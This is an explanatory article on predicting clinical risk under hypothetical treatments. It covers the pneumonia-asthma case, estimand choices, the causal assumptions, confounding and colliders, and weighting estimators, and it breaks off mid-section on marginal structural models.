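# Predicting outcomes under hypothetical interventions in clinical and policy risk models

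## What does a risk score mean when people act on it?

A clinical risk model uses facts known at the time to estimate the probability that a person will have some outcome, such as death or a heart attack. Statisticians fit these models to the records of earlier patients, and doctors use the estimates to help decide whom to treat. But some of those earlier patients received treatment that changed their recorded outcomes. Prediction under intervention, also called counterfactual prediction, aims to estimate what a person's risk would be if they followed a specified course of treatment, including no treatment. Courts, child welfare agencies, economic forecasters and epidemic modellers face a similar problem.

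In a 1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh, researchers hoped to cut costs by finding pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. One method learned if-then rules. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), on one of the project's datasets it learned a strange rule that gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

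Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked well. A talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds a second likely cause, which is that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. If a doctor sends an asthmatic patient home because the model gives her a low risk score, she keeps any advantage of arriving early but loses the intensive care that helped produce that score.

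Cooper and colleagues knew their data had this gap. Their database held only inpatients, so they had to assume that anyone very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They wrote that ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but that such a trial would be unethical because it would send some severely ill people home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) acknowledged the same gap in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, the paper on the rule-learning program. One of their rule sets labelled 1,521 of 4,352 test patients "low risk". Only 15 of those died, which met the 1% death rate that the project's clinicians wanted, but all 1,521 had been in hospital.

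The team preferred logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, to a more accurate neural network because nobody could inspect the network for other rules like the asthma one. The formula had also picked up the asthma pattern, but a person could find the weight on asthma and set it to zero or make it positive. Although this removes a dangerous recommendation, nobody can learn from the records how far to move the weight, because they contain no asthmatic patients treated at home.

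Caruana (2022), in the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the model is good for health insurers but needs fixing before it informs treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care that hospitals actually provide, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

### The terms

The insurer and the doctor want different *estimands*. An estimand is the exact quantity a model or study tries to estimate, such as the probability that this patient dies within 60 days if she goes home. Statisticians write estimands with *potential outcomes*, the outcomes a person would have under each stated action, whether or not anyone takes it. For the asthmatic patient, $Y_1$ records whether she would die if the hospital admitted her, and $Y_0$ whether she would die if it sent her home (1 for death, 0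 for survival). Her records can show only one of these outcomes.

Write $X$ for what the doctor knows about her at the time of prediction, $A$ for treatment (here, admission) and $Y$ for the outcome that actually occurs. The doctor needs the *untreated risk*, $P(Y_0=1 \mid X)$. An ordinary model estimates the *risk under current care*, $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, which mixes treated and untreated people:

$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = P(A=1 \mid X)\,P(Y_1=1 \mid A=1, X) + P(A=0 \mid X)\,P(Y_0=1 \mid A=0, X)$$

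Everyone in the pneumonia database was an inpatient, so $P(A=0 \mid X)$ is zero and the second term drops out. More inpatient data would not have helped estimate $Y_0$.

The usual checks on a model would not have caught the problem either. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. If a model gives a hundred patients a 5% risk of death, about five of them should die. *Discrimination* is how well the model ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not. Its common measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. An AUC of 0.86 means that, given one random patient who died and one who survived, the model assigns the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time. Both checks use the outcomes that happened under the care patients received. The pneumonia test patients had been in the same hospitals as the training patients,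 so a model did better on these checks if it gave asthma a low score. Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to the 14,199 patients, and it reached an AUC of 0.857. It still contained the asthma pattern, along with similarly suspicious "protective" effects of chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

### Four things a risk can mean

Admission for pneumonia happens at the start, but many treatments begin after the prediction and before the outcome, which is known as treatment drop-in. The modeller then has to decide how to handle the people who started treatment. *Prediction meets causal inference* (Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) adapts a European Medicines Agency guideline on clinical trials into four possible targets for a prediction model. In the paper's notation, $T$ is the time until the event, $V$ the time until treatment starts, $X(0)$ the patient's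 characteristics at the moment of prediction and $t_{hor}$ the horizon.

They tried all four on 2,045 Dutch patients who began dialysis between 1997 and 2007, with death as the event and a kidney transplant as the treatment. The last column below gives their results for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood.

| Target | Formula | Clinical example | Ten-year risk in the dialysis data |
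|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | $P(T \le t_{hor} \mid X(0))$ | Heart attack or stroke, where some people will start statins | 43% |
| Composite | $P(\min(T,V) \le t_{hor} \mid X(0))$ | Cardiovascular death, heart attack, or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart | 95% |
| While untreated | $P(T \le t_{hor},\, T < V \mid X(0))$ | Death on the waiting list for a liver transplant | 34% |
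| Hypothetical | $P(T^{v=\infty} \le t_{hor} \mid X(0))$ | Natural pregnancy, without IVF | 59–62% |

"Ignore treatment" counts every death, before or after a transplant, and gives the risk under current care. The composite counts a death or a transplant, whichever comes first, so the 95% means that only one patient in twenty is still alive without a transplant after ten years. This measure is useful when treatment is a sign that the event was about to happen, or when a health planner wants to know how long people will stay on dialysis. "While untreated" counts a death only if it comes before a transplant, which suits treatments that are in short supply.

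The hypothetical target is the untreated risk. $T^{v=\infty}$ is the time at which the patient would die without a transplant, so it is a potential outcome like $Y_0$, but measured as a time. The range of 59–62% comes from four ways of estimating the untreated risk. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because all four relied on a few recorded variables and transplant teams may have chosen healthier patients for unrecorded reasons.

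Of the four, only the hypothetical risk can guide a decision to start the treatment in question. Suppose doctors read the 43% as the risk of staying on dialysis and concluded that 50-year-olds could safely wait. They would perform fewer transplants, more patients would die, and the 43% would no longer be accurate, because it depended on transplants continuing at the old rate. Like the composite and while-untreated risks, it holds for new patients only if doctors keep treating as they did in the development data, and a doctor who uses it to change treatment breaks that condition. The hypothetical risk still holds after such a change because it is defined as the risk without treatment. Estimating it requires strong assumptions about who received treatment and why, and the doctor also needs the risk with treatment or a good estimate of how much the treatment helps.

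The first and last rows of the table coincide in one case. If treatment is timed by exactly the rule that clinicians followed in the data, the hypothetical risk equals the ignore-treatment risk. So the ignore-treatment risk is also a hypothetical risk, the one that applies if everybody carries on as before. This is often the risk an insurer needs.

A modeller needs to predict what would happen without a treatment only if the model will help doctors allocate that treatment. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* (Pajouheshnia, Damen and colleagues, 2017) calls such treatments "guided" and separates them from "background" treatments, which patients get anyway. For a model that helps to allocate kidneys, the transplant is guided and dialysis is background. A change in background care can still make the predictions less accurate.

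Researchers have rarely stated this choice openly. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models of death on dialysis. For five models, researchers stopped following patients at transplantation, which amounts to choosing the hypothetical target, but didn't explain how this changed the meaning of the risk. For three they counted deaths after transplantation, for three they excluded patients who received transplants, and for five they didn't mention how they handled transplantation. Pajouheshnia and colleagues reviewed 302 articles on cardiovascular models and found three that reported changes in medication during follow-up.

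### QRISK3 and the statins

QRISK3 estimates the ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke and related disease for people in England. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle built it from the general-practice records of 7,889,803 people aged 25 to 84 (*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, 2017). Under the national guidance they followed, a risk of 10% or more counts as high. Doctors use the score when they discuss whether to start a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug.

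The developers excluded anyone already taking statins at the outset, but the score still isn't an untreated risk, because they kept following people who started the drug later. Of the people followed, 696,387 (8.8%) started statins before they developed cardiovascular disease or their records ended. Where statins prevented a heart attack, the records show a person with certain risk factors and no heart attack, which lowers the model's risk estimate for people with those factors.

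Statin use during follow-up probably distorts the predictions little when averaged over the whole cohort, since 92.5% of the follow-up time was free of statins. But doctors prescribe statins to people they think are at high risk, so the distortion should be concentrated around the treatment threshold. Suppose a group of patients has an untreated risk of 11%, and half of them start a statin soon after the prediction, which cuts their risk by a quarter, to 8.25%. The group's recorded risk is then about 9.6%. A model that reproduces that figure perfectly will put the next such patient below the 10% threshold, and her doctor may decide that she doesn't need a statin, even though her risk without one is 11%.

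QRISK3's published performance figures do not show how well it predicts risk without statins. The model discriminates well, with a C statistic (a relative of the AUC for data with follow-up times) of 0.88 in women and 0.86 in men. Its predictions were somewhat low, averaging 4.7% against an observed 5.8% in women and 6.4% against 7.5% in men. The observed risks include the effect of statins, so if the drugs work, the risks without them would have been even higher.

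### Are ordinary models unfit for clinical use?

Some researchers conclude that models of this kind should not inform treatment at all. In *The risks of risk assessment*, Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) argue that most prediction models have "causal blind spots" and that the obvious fixes also fail.

One such fix is to enter treatment into the model as a predictor, so that a doctor can switch it from yes to no and compare the risks. The PREDICT equations, which researchers developed using data from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, allow this. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes blood-pressure medication, they give a five-year cardiovascular risk of 11%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%, but this does not mean she should stop taking her pills. People on the medication probably had a history of high blood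 pressure that the model left out, and that history raised both their chance of a prescription and their chance of disease. Fitting the model only to untreated people also gives about 8%, because they differ from the people who were treated.

Risk models are commonly built using only patients who received the treatment. A review of models for patients on ECMO, a form of heart-lung bypass, found that all 58 studies had used only patients who received it. In 11 of the studies, the stated main aim was to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO.

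*The risks of risk assessment* likewise warns against inferring what to do from a patient's risk under current care. The risk may be low because of the treatment. A high risk does not show that more treatment would help, because the model does not predict the patient's outcome under more treatment. The paper recommends specifying the decision in advance and predicting the outcome under each option. Models that do not do this should be used only for other purposes, such as planning care or offering patients psychological support.

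Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, take the other side, though they are replying to a different article, in which Krishnadas and colleagues wrote that any non-causal prediction model in psychiatry "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse". Seyedsalehi and colleagues find this overstated. They point out that clinicians can use ordinary models to tell patients what to expect, and researchers can use them to select trial participants, without making a causal claim. They also argue that if trials have shown that an intervention lowers risk on average, it makes sense to offer it to the people a model identifies as being at highest risk. An intervention that cuts risk by a quarter prevents five events per hundred people at 20% risk, and half an event per hundred at 2%.

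OxMIV, for example, is a tool that estimates the risk that a person with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within one year. A high score can prompt a clinician to assess the person further and perhaps offer treatment for substance misuse, more frequent follow-up or help with unstable housing.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Seyedsalehi and colleagues endorse the 2020 four-target framework and agree that choosing between treatment A, treatment B and no treatment requires causal methods. The remaining dispute is whether a high risk under current care is a good enough reason to add an intervention. It seems a decent reason when the intervention adds to existing care rather than replacing it, and when trials have tested it on similar people. The case is weaker when resources are limited, because giving more to high scorers then means giving less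 to low scorers. Some patients may score low on a tool like OxMIV because a clinic already sees them every week, and giving their appointments to other patients would recreate the asthma problem.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues also point out that a causal model needs data on every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome, with repeated measurements where those factors change over time. No test on the data can confirm that nothing is missing. Checking the finished model is also hard, because no patient's outcome can be observed both with and without treatment. An ordinary model avoids these requirements only because it estimates a different quantity, so a doctor who needs the untreated risk still needs a model that meets them.

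## When can past records reveal the risk without treatment?

Suppose 1,000 people have a disease, which is severe in 400 of them and mild in 600. Without treatment, 30% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones would end up in hospital within a year. A drug halves the risk in both groups. Doctors give it to 300 of the severe patients and 120 of the mild ones, and a year later the records look like this:

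| Group | People | Went to hospital | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Mild, treated | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 480 | 48 | 10% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 129 | 12.9% |

If nobody had taken the drug, 120 severe patients and 60 mild ones would have gone to hospital, so the average untreated risk is 18%. The risk under current care is only 12.9%, because the drug kept 51 people out of hospital. Dropping the treated people from the data raises the estimate only to 13.4% (78 of the remaining 580), because doctors treated most of the severe patients and those left are mostly mild cases. Comparing that 13.4% with the 12.1% risk among the treated also makes the drug look nearly useless.

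The same records can still yield the right answer of 18%, provided that three assumptions hold.

### The three assumptions

Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, state the assumptions for any level of treatment. For the untreated risk, these are the following, where $A=0$ means a person went untreated and $X$ stands for the recorded characteristics.

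*Consistency* means that if $A=0$, then $Y=Y_0$. An untreated person's outcome is the outcome the modeller means by "without treatment". This can fail when "untreated" covers several different things.

*Exchangeability*, written $Y_0 \perp A \mid X$, means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared without it. In the example, doctors may treat severe patients more often than mild ones, but among severe patients they must not favour those who would have done worst without treatment. This assumption is also called "no unmeasured confounding". A *confounder* is a variable that affects both who gets treatment and what happens to them. Severity is a confounder here, but the analysis can adjust for it because the records include it.

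*Positivity* requires that every kind of person $x$ in the population had some chance of going untreated, or $P(A=0 \mid X=x)>0$. Estimating the effect of the drug would also require that every kind of person had some chance of getting it, but estimating the untreated risk does not. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, suggest leaving out cases that don't meet this condition, since the decision in those cases is nearly certain and the model has nothing to add.

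A modeller can check positivity by counting untreated people of each kind. Exchangeability is harder to check because it concerns what would have happened to treated people without treatment, which nobody observed. Discussing it with the clinicians who made the treatment decisions is more useful than any test on the data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that real decision systems often violate these assumptions and recommends checking how far the results depend on them.

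### From the assumptions to the 18%

The proof takes two steps:

$$E[Y_0 \mid X] \;=\; E[Y_0 \mid X, A=0] \;=\; E[Y \mid X, A=0]$$

$E$ means the average, and for an outcome coded 0 or 1 the average is the risk. The first equals sign uses exchangeability. If treatment is unrelated to $Y_0$ among people with the same $X$, the untreated people in that group have the same average $Y_0$ as the whole group. Positivity ensures there are untreated people to average over. The second equals sign uses consistency, which means that the recorded outcome $Y$ equals $Y_0$ for untreated people. The right-hand side contains only recorded quantities.

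In the example, this gives an untreated risk of 30% for severe patients and 10% for mild ones. To get the risk for the whole population, the modeller averages these figures using the proportions of severe and mild patients among all 1,000 people, a method known as standardisation:

$$E[Y_0] = \sum_x P(X=x)\,E[Y \mid X=x, A=0] = 0.4 \times 30\% + 0.6 \times 10\% = 18\%$$

The earlier figure of 13.4% came from the same two risks, but averaged over the 580 untreated people, of whom only 17% were severe.

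Inverse probability weighting reaches the same answer by another route. It counts each untreated person more heavily the less likely such a person was to go untreated:

$$E[Y_0] = E\!\left[\frac{I(A=0)}{P(A=0 \mid X)}\,Y\right]$$

Here $I(A=0)$ is 1 for untreated people and 0 for treated people, so only untreated people count. A severe patient had a 100 in 400 chance of going untreated, so each untreated severe patient counts as four people. A mild patient had a 480 in 600 chance, so each untreated mild patient counts as 1.25 people. With these weights, the 580 untreated people represent 400 severe and 600 mild patients, as in the original population. Their weighted hospital stays add up to $30 \times 4 + 48 \times 1.25 = 180$, or 18% of the 1,000 people.

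The two methods agree because, among people with the same $X$, the average of $I(A=0)\,Y$ is $P(A=0 \mid X)\,E[Y \mid X, A=0]$. Dividing by $P(A=0 \mid X)$ leaves $E[Y \mid X, A=0]$, the quantity from the proof. If positivity fails, this step divides by zero. With dozens of characteristics instead of one, a modeller needs a statistical model to estimate either the risks or the treatment probabilities, and the two methods can then give different answers.

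### Variables that only the modeller needs

A doctor using the finished model may not know everything that the modeller knew. Perhaps grading the severity of the disease takes a scan, and the model is for a clinic without a scanner. Boyer and colleagues therefore separate $X$, the variables that make exchangeability hold in the training data, from $X^*$, the smaller set that is available when someone uses the model. The risk that the clinic needs is

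$$E[Y_0 \mid X^*] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid X, A=0]\;\big|\;X^*\big]$$

The modeller first works out the untreated risk using all of $X$, then averages it over people who share the same $X^*$.

Suppose the clinic knows only whether a patient is older or younger. Half of the 1,000 people are older. Of the 500 older people, 300 are severe cases, compared with 100 of the 500 younger people. Age makes no difference to risk or treatment once severity is known. The untreated risk is $0.6 \times 30\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 22\%$ for an older patient and 14% for a younger one. A modeller who ignored severity and looked at untreated people in each age group would get about 16% for older patients and 11% for younger ones.

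The 22% estimate is less informative than a prediction based on severity, since no older patient has a risk of exactly 22%. But unlike the 16% estimate, it is correct on average for older patients. The clinic can make this prediction without the scan as long as the training data include scan results. If the training data lack them too, neither standardisation nor weighting can correct the estimate.

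Boyer and colleagues used this separation in a model of heart disease and stroke risk without statins. The finished model uses familiar facts such as age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. They also used patients' histories to adjust for who started statins.

Including every available variable in $X$ can break exchangeability. Which variables are a problem depends on what causes what.

### When a medicine looks harmful

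The PREDICT equations from New Zealand show what happens when a confounder is missing. They put a woman's five-year cardiovascular risk at 11% on blood-pressure medication and 8% off it. Pylypchuk, Wells and colleagues (2018) developed the equations in *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction equations in 400 000 primary care patients*, using data from 401,752 people aged 30 to 74, of whom 15,386 had a cardiovascular event. About a quarter of the women and a fifth of the men were taking blood-pressure medication when they joined the study.

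In the equations, the medication has a hazard ratio of 1.40 for women and 1.34 for men. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups have an event, so 1.40 means a rate 40% higher among women on the medication than among otherwise similar women in the data. The ratio varies with blood pressure, and at the woman's reading of 120 it is about 1.45, enough to raise an 8% risk to 11%. Van Geloven's (2024) slides, *Prediction under interventions*, describe her as 75 with no other recorded illness.

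The missing confounder is probably her history of high blood pressure. We can estimate $E[Y \mid X, A=0]$ by setting the medication entry to "no" or by refitting the equations to untreated people. By the proof above, this expectation equals the untreated risk only if $X$ contains all the confounders.

The blood pressure reading probably distorts the comparison too. The medication works mainly by lowering blood pressure, so blood pressure is a *mediator*, a variable through which a treatment affects the outcome. The equations compare women who have the same reading now, but one may have reached 120 only by taking pills, while another has never been above it. Holding the reading fixed removes much of the pills' benefit from the comparison and leaves the difference in the women's blood pressure histories.

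Neither problem makes the equations bad at predicting risk under current care, where knowing that someone takes the medication helps. According to *Evidence supporting the choice of a new cardiovascular risk equation for Australia*, PREDICT met seven of the eight selection criteria in a comparison of ten equations.

### Did smoking protect people from covid?

Early in the covid-19 pandemic, Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *OpenSAFELY*, linked the general-practice records of 17,278,392 adults in England to 10,926 deaths involving the disease. In their main model, current smokers appeared to have a lower risk of dying. The result depended on which other variables they included:

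| Variables included besides smoking | Hazard ratio for current smoking (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity | 1.07 (0.98–1.18) |
| Age, sex and chronic respiratory disease | 0.98 (0.90–1.06) |
| All the risk factors in the study | 0.89 (0.82–0.97) |

Smoking causes lung disease, and lung disease may make covid more deadly. A model that includes lung disease compares smokers with non-smokers with similar lung health, so its estimate of smoking's effect leaves out any harm that smoking does by causing lung disease.

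A mediator alone could hide the harm of smoking, but it would not make smoking look protective. Van Geloven and colleagues describe how smoking could look protective if lung disease is also a *collider*, a variable with two or more separate causes. Suppose that people get lung disease either because they smoke or because they carry a certain gene, which one person in ten has. Among people with lung disease, every non-smoker must carry the gene, but only one smoker in ten does. If the gene also makes covid more deadly, non-smokers with lung disease will die more often than smokers with lung disease, even if smoking has no effect on covid. The gene is hypothetical, but any unrecorded cause of both lung disease and covid death would have a similar effect.

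Williamson and colleagues warned against treating their estimates as causal effects, and they ran the extra analyses in the table because the smoking result looked odd. Their demographic model suggests that smoking made little difference or raised the risk slightly. But according to van Geloven and colleagues, policy-makers at first took the main result to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its policy of shielding vulnerable people.

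The study's results for high blood pressure followed a similar pattern. The hazard ratio was 1.09 with only age and sex in the model and 0.89 with all variables included, and most of the fall came from adding diabetes and obesity. But obesity is more likely to be a cause of high blood pressure than a consequence of it, so it is probably a confounder and belongs in the model. Adding a confounder can change a hazard ratio in the same way as adding a mediator. A modeller has to know which variable affects which to tell them apart, and this knowledge usually comes from outside the data.

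Colliders can also enter through the choice of people to study. Some researchers built models of covid infection from data that volunteers entered in a phone app. Van Geloven and colleagues suppose that people who exercise little and people with covid symptoms are both more likely to use such an app. Users who exercise a lot would then more often have joined because they had symptoms. Exercise would therefore be associated with infection among users, even if the two were unrelated in the population. Adding app use to the model as a variable could not help, because everyone in the data uses the app.

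### When nobody went untreated

Models that predict death on ECMO, a form of heart-lung bypass, violate positivity because researchers built all of them from patients already on ECMO, even when they wanted to help doctors decide whether to start it. *Prognostic models for mortality risk in patients requiring ECMO*, a review by Pladet, Barten and colleagues (2023), found 58 such models in 46 articles.

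About two-thirds of the models use measurements from before ECMO began, so a doctor could enter the details of a patient still awaiting a decision and get a risk. But that risk is based on patients whom earlier doctors had chosen for ECMO. It might be a fair estimate of $Y_1$, the outcome with ECMO, if the records contain everything that guided those choices. The data can't be used to estimate $Y_0$ because, as with the pneumonia inpatients, $P(A=0 \mid X)$ is zero for everyone, so there are no untreated people to average over or weight.

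In a follow-up article, *Clinical decision support for ExtraCorporeal Membrane Oxygenation*, Pladet, Luijken and colleagues (2023) write that a model for this decision needs data that include people who did not receive ECMO. They also doubt that doctors always need the untreated risk, because ECMO is often a last attempt to save a life. For such cases, they suggest predicting the risk under the current policy for allocating ECMO. They seem only partly right. If nearly every candidate would die without ECMO, doctors don't need a model of the untreated risk, but they still need the risk with ECMO, which differs from the risk under current policy because the latter combines patients who got ECMO with patients who did not.

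### What counts as "no treatment"?

Suppose the records show that 10% of people who took no blood-pressure medication had a heart attack or stroke. Half of them saw a nurse regularly and changed their diet, and 8% of this half had a heart attack or stroke. The other half never came back to the clinic, and 12% of that half had one. The 10% is an accurate average, but it is not the risk of a new patient who declines medication and sees the nurse. The average will also change if more people start seeing the nurse.

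This is a failure of consistency, because the "untreated" outcomes in the records come from different versions of going untreated. Boyer and colleagues think that hidden versions of a treatment are especially likely in data that were not collected to study it, such as electronic health records. "No care" is an even vaguer category. A pneumonia patient sent home from the hospital might have antibiotics and a daily visit from a nurse, or neither, so her "risk without care" is not a single quantity that a modeller could estimate from the records. The modeller can predict her risk at home with antibiotics and a phone call after two days, if the records show which patients had that care.

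Predicting the risk under current care is also vague. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that current care is often poorly defined, so it is hard to know what current care would mean for a particular patient, or what treating her "more aggressively" than that would involve.

Consistency can also fail if patients would behave differently knowing that a treatment was unavailable, as van Geloven and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper on the four targets. Someone who could not get statins might try harder to stop smoking, and her risk would then differ from that of people who could get statins but didn't take them. They consider this a smaller obstacle than unmeasured confounding. A separate failure occurs when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, as with infectious diseases.

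The timing of treatment can also be vague. Van Geloven takes the phrase "five-year cardiovascular risk if patient decides not to use blood-pressure lowering medication" and asks whether the patient may start using it tomorrow. Asking for her risk if she never takes such medication during the five years is clearer, but the assumptions then have to cover every point at which she might have started.

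### Treatment that can start later

Suppose a doctor sees a patient today and again in a year, and can prescribe blood-pressure medication at each visit. The records contain $X_0$ at the first visit and $X_1$ at the second, the treatment decisions are $A_0$ and $A_1$, and $Y_{00}$ is the patient's outcome if she goes untreated both times. The blood pressure reading in $X_1$ is a confounder for the second decision, because a high reading makes a prescription more likely and also predicts heart disease. The same reading also mediates the first decision's effect, because medication from the first visit lowers it.

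Omitting the second reading therefore leaves the analysis confounded. But adding it to an ordinary model as another predictor hides part of the earlier treatment's effect and can also create a collider problem. If two patients have the same reading at the second visit but only one has been taking medication, the one on medication probably has some other problem that keeps her blood pressure up. A doctor making a prediction today also doesn't have next year's reading.

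The solution is to apply the three assumptions visit by visit. Exchangeability now has two parts:

$$Y_{00} \perp A_0 \mid X_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y_{00} \perp A_1 \mid X_0, X_1, A_0=0$$

Each decision must be unrelated to the untreated outcome, given what the records contain up to that visit. Positivity requires that patients of every kind had some chance of staying untreated at each visit. Consistency must hold for the second reading as well as for the outcome, so that the $X_1$ of a person who was untreated at the first visit is the reading she would have without treatment. The untreated risk is then

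$$E[Y_{00} \mid X_0] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid X_0, X_1, A_0=0, A_1=0]\;\big|\;X_0, A_0=0\big]$$

The inner average is the risk at each possible second reading among people who went untreated at both visits. The outer average takes the mean of these risks over the second readings of everyone who went untreated at the first visit, including those who then started medication. This accounts for the second reading without requiring the doctor to know it today.

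The weighting version multiplies the probabilities of going untreated at each visit. If a patient had an 80% chance of going untreated at the first visit and, given her later reading, a 50% chance at the second, she counts as $1/(0.8 \times 0.5) = 2.5$ people. With more visits, the product includes more probabilities and fewer people remain untreated throughout. If a fifth of the untreated patients start treatment each year, only about 11% are still untreated after ten years, and some of them will have very large weights. Boyer and colleagues note that with many time points there may be too few such people to use these formulas directly, so modellers have to add assumptions and use data from people who followed other courses of treatment.

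Van Geloven and colleagues explain that if every patient with a certain characteristic has started treatment within a year, the data contain no information about such patients' untreated outcomes after that. In such cases, the only remedy may be to predict less far ahead.

Repeat predictions are also difficult because earlier treatment may have changed a patient's risk factors. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes models for repeated visits, applied to the records of 4 million people in the UK. One model handles several interventions at once by using mediators that also serve as predictors. Its predictions differed from observed risks by about half a percentage point on average, and a revised version reduced this to a tenth of a point. The method assumes that the modeller knows how treatments, risk factors and outcomes affect one another. A close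 match between predicted and observed risks is not enough to confirm that assumption, because the PREDICT equations can also match observed risks while giving the wrong answer about stopping a medicine.

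## How is a model of untreated risk built?

When the records contain dozens of characteristics, a modeller has to fit statistical models instead of counting people in each group. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) searched the health literature up to the end of 2019 and found only 13 papers with suitable methods. Ten estimated everything from observational records, and three also used treatment effects from trials or other outside evidence.

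### An outcome model for the untreated

In the simplest case, treatment starts straight after the prediction or not at all. The modeller fits a model to the outcomes of untreated people, using all the characteristics in $X$, and then uses it to predict untreated risk for everyone, including people who got the treatment.

If the doctor will know only the smaller set $X^*$, the modeller must add a second step. Boyer and colleagues suggest fitting another model that predicts the first model's output from $X^*$. In the earlier example, regressing the first model's risks on age gives the correct 22% for older patients and 14% for younger ones. The modeller can also use the first model's risks to simulate a 0 or 1 outcome for each person, then fit an ordinary logistic regression to the simulated outcomes.

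Weighting needs only one outcome model. The modeller fits it to the untreated people, with $X^*$ as the predictors, and weights each person by $1/P(A=0 \mid X)$. Standard software can do this.

Neither route uses the outcomes of treated people, who were 420 of the 1,000 in the example. Both are also unreliable where almost everyone was treated. An outcome model extrapolates from milder patients and gives a risk that looks precise, with no sign of the problem. Weighting gives a handful of untreated people very large weights, which makes the estimate unstable, but the modeller can see why.

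A *doubly robust estimator* combines the outcome model with a propensity model, which estimates each person's probability of treatment. It is right if either model is right. For each person the modeller computes

$$\hat\mu(X) + \frac{I(A=0)}{\hat P(A=0 \mid X)}\,\big(Y-\hat\mu(X)\big)$$

where $\hat\mu(X)$ is the outcome model's prediction, and then averages the results. Suppose the outcome model wrongly ignores severity and gives everyone a 13.4% risk. It expects about 13.4 hospital stays among the 100 untreated severe patients, but there were 30. Those 16.6 missing stays count four times each, which adds 66.2. Among the 480 untreated mild patients the model expects 16.6 stays too many, and these count 1.25 times each, which subtracts 20.7. The net correction is 45.5 stays per 1,000 people, and it raises the estimate from 13.4% to the correct 18%. If the outcome model is right and the weights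 are wrong, the errors cancel within each severity group and the wrong weights do no harm. If both models are wrong, the estimator offers no such guarantee.

### Stopping the clock when treatment starts

Treatment drop-in calls for other methods. A common one is *censoring*, in which the modeller uses each person's data only up to the time they start treatment.

Suppose 1,000 people look identical at the time of prediction. A year later nobody has had a heart attack, but 500 people have got worse. Without treatment, 40% of those 500 and 10% of the other 500 would have a heart attack in the second year, so the untreated risk is 25%. At the one-year visit, doctors start a drug for 400 of the people who got worse and 100 of those who stayed stable. Of the people left untreated, 100 had got worse and 400 were stable, and 40 in each group have a heart attack. Censoring the treated people therefore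 gives an estimated risk of 80 in 500, or 16%.

The estimate is too low because censoring assumes that the people who started treatment would, without it, have fared like those who did not start. Deleting the 500 treated people from the data also gives 16%. Adding more baseline characteristics to the model cannot help, since everyone looked the same at baseline. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that censoring without weights works only if treatment decisions depended solely on the baseline characteristics in the model. They consider this implausible in most of healthcare, where doctors respond to how a patient is doing.

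Inverse probability of censoring weighting corrects the estimate. Patients who got worse had a one in five chance of staying untreated, so each of the 100 who stayed untreated counts as five people. Each untreated stable patient counts as 1.25. The weighted total is $40 \times 5 + 40 \times 1.25 = 250$ heart attacks per 1,000 people, or 25%.

With real records, the modeller uses the patient's latest measurements to estimate the chance of starting treatment in each period of follow-up, and builds up the weights visit by visit, as before. The final model is usually a weighted Cox regression, which relates the rate of events to the baseline characteristics, so a doctor can use it without knowing any later measurements.

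Censoring also discards information. In the Dutch dialysis study, 749 of the 2,045 patients received a kidney transplant, and 248 of the 1,470 deaths happened after a transplant. Censoring patients at transplantation excludes those deaths from the analysis.

### Marginal structural models

A marginal structural model keeps the follow-up data from after treatment starts and also estimates the treatment's effect. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018) adapted the method to risk prediction in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*. They distinguish a patient's risk if she does not start treatment today from her risk if she never starts it.

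The records must show treatment and confounders at every visit. The modeller first gives each person a weight:

$$w = \prod_{k} \frac{P(A_k \mid \text{earlier treatment},\, X_0)}{P(A_k \mid \text{earlier treatment},\, X_0,\dots,X_k)}$$

Each probability is the chance of receiving the treatment the person actually had at visit $k$. The denominator uses everything recorded up to that visit, and the numerator uses only the baseline characteristics and earlier treatment. The numerator keeps the weights from becoming unnecessarily large.

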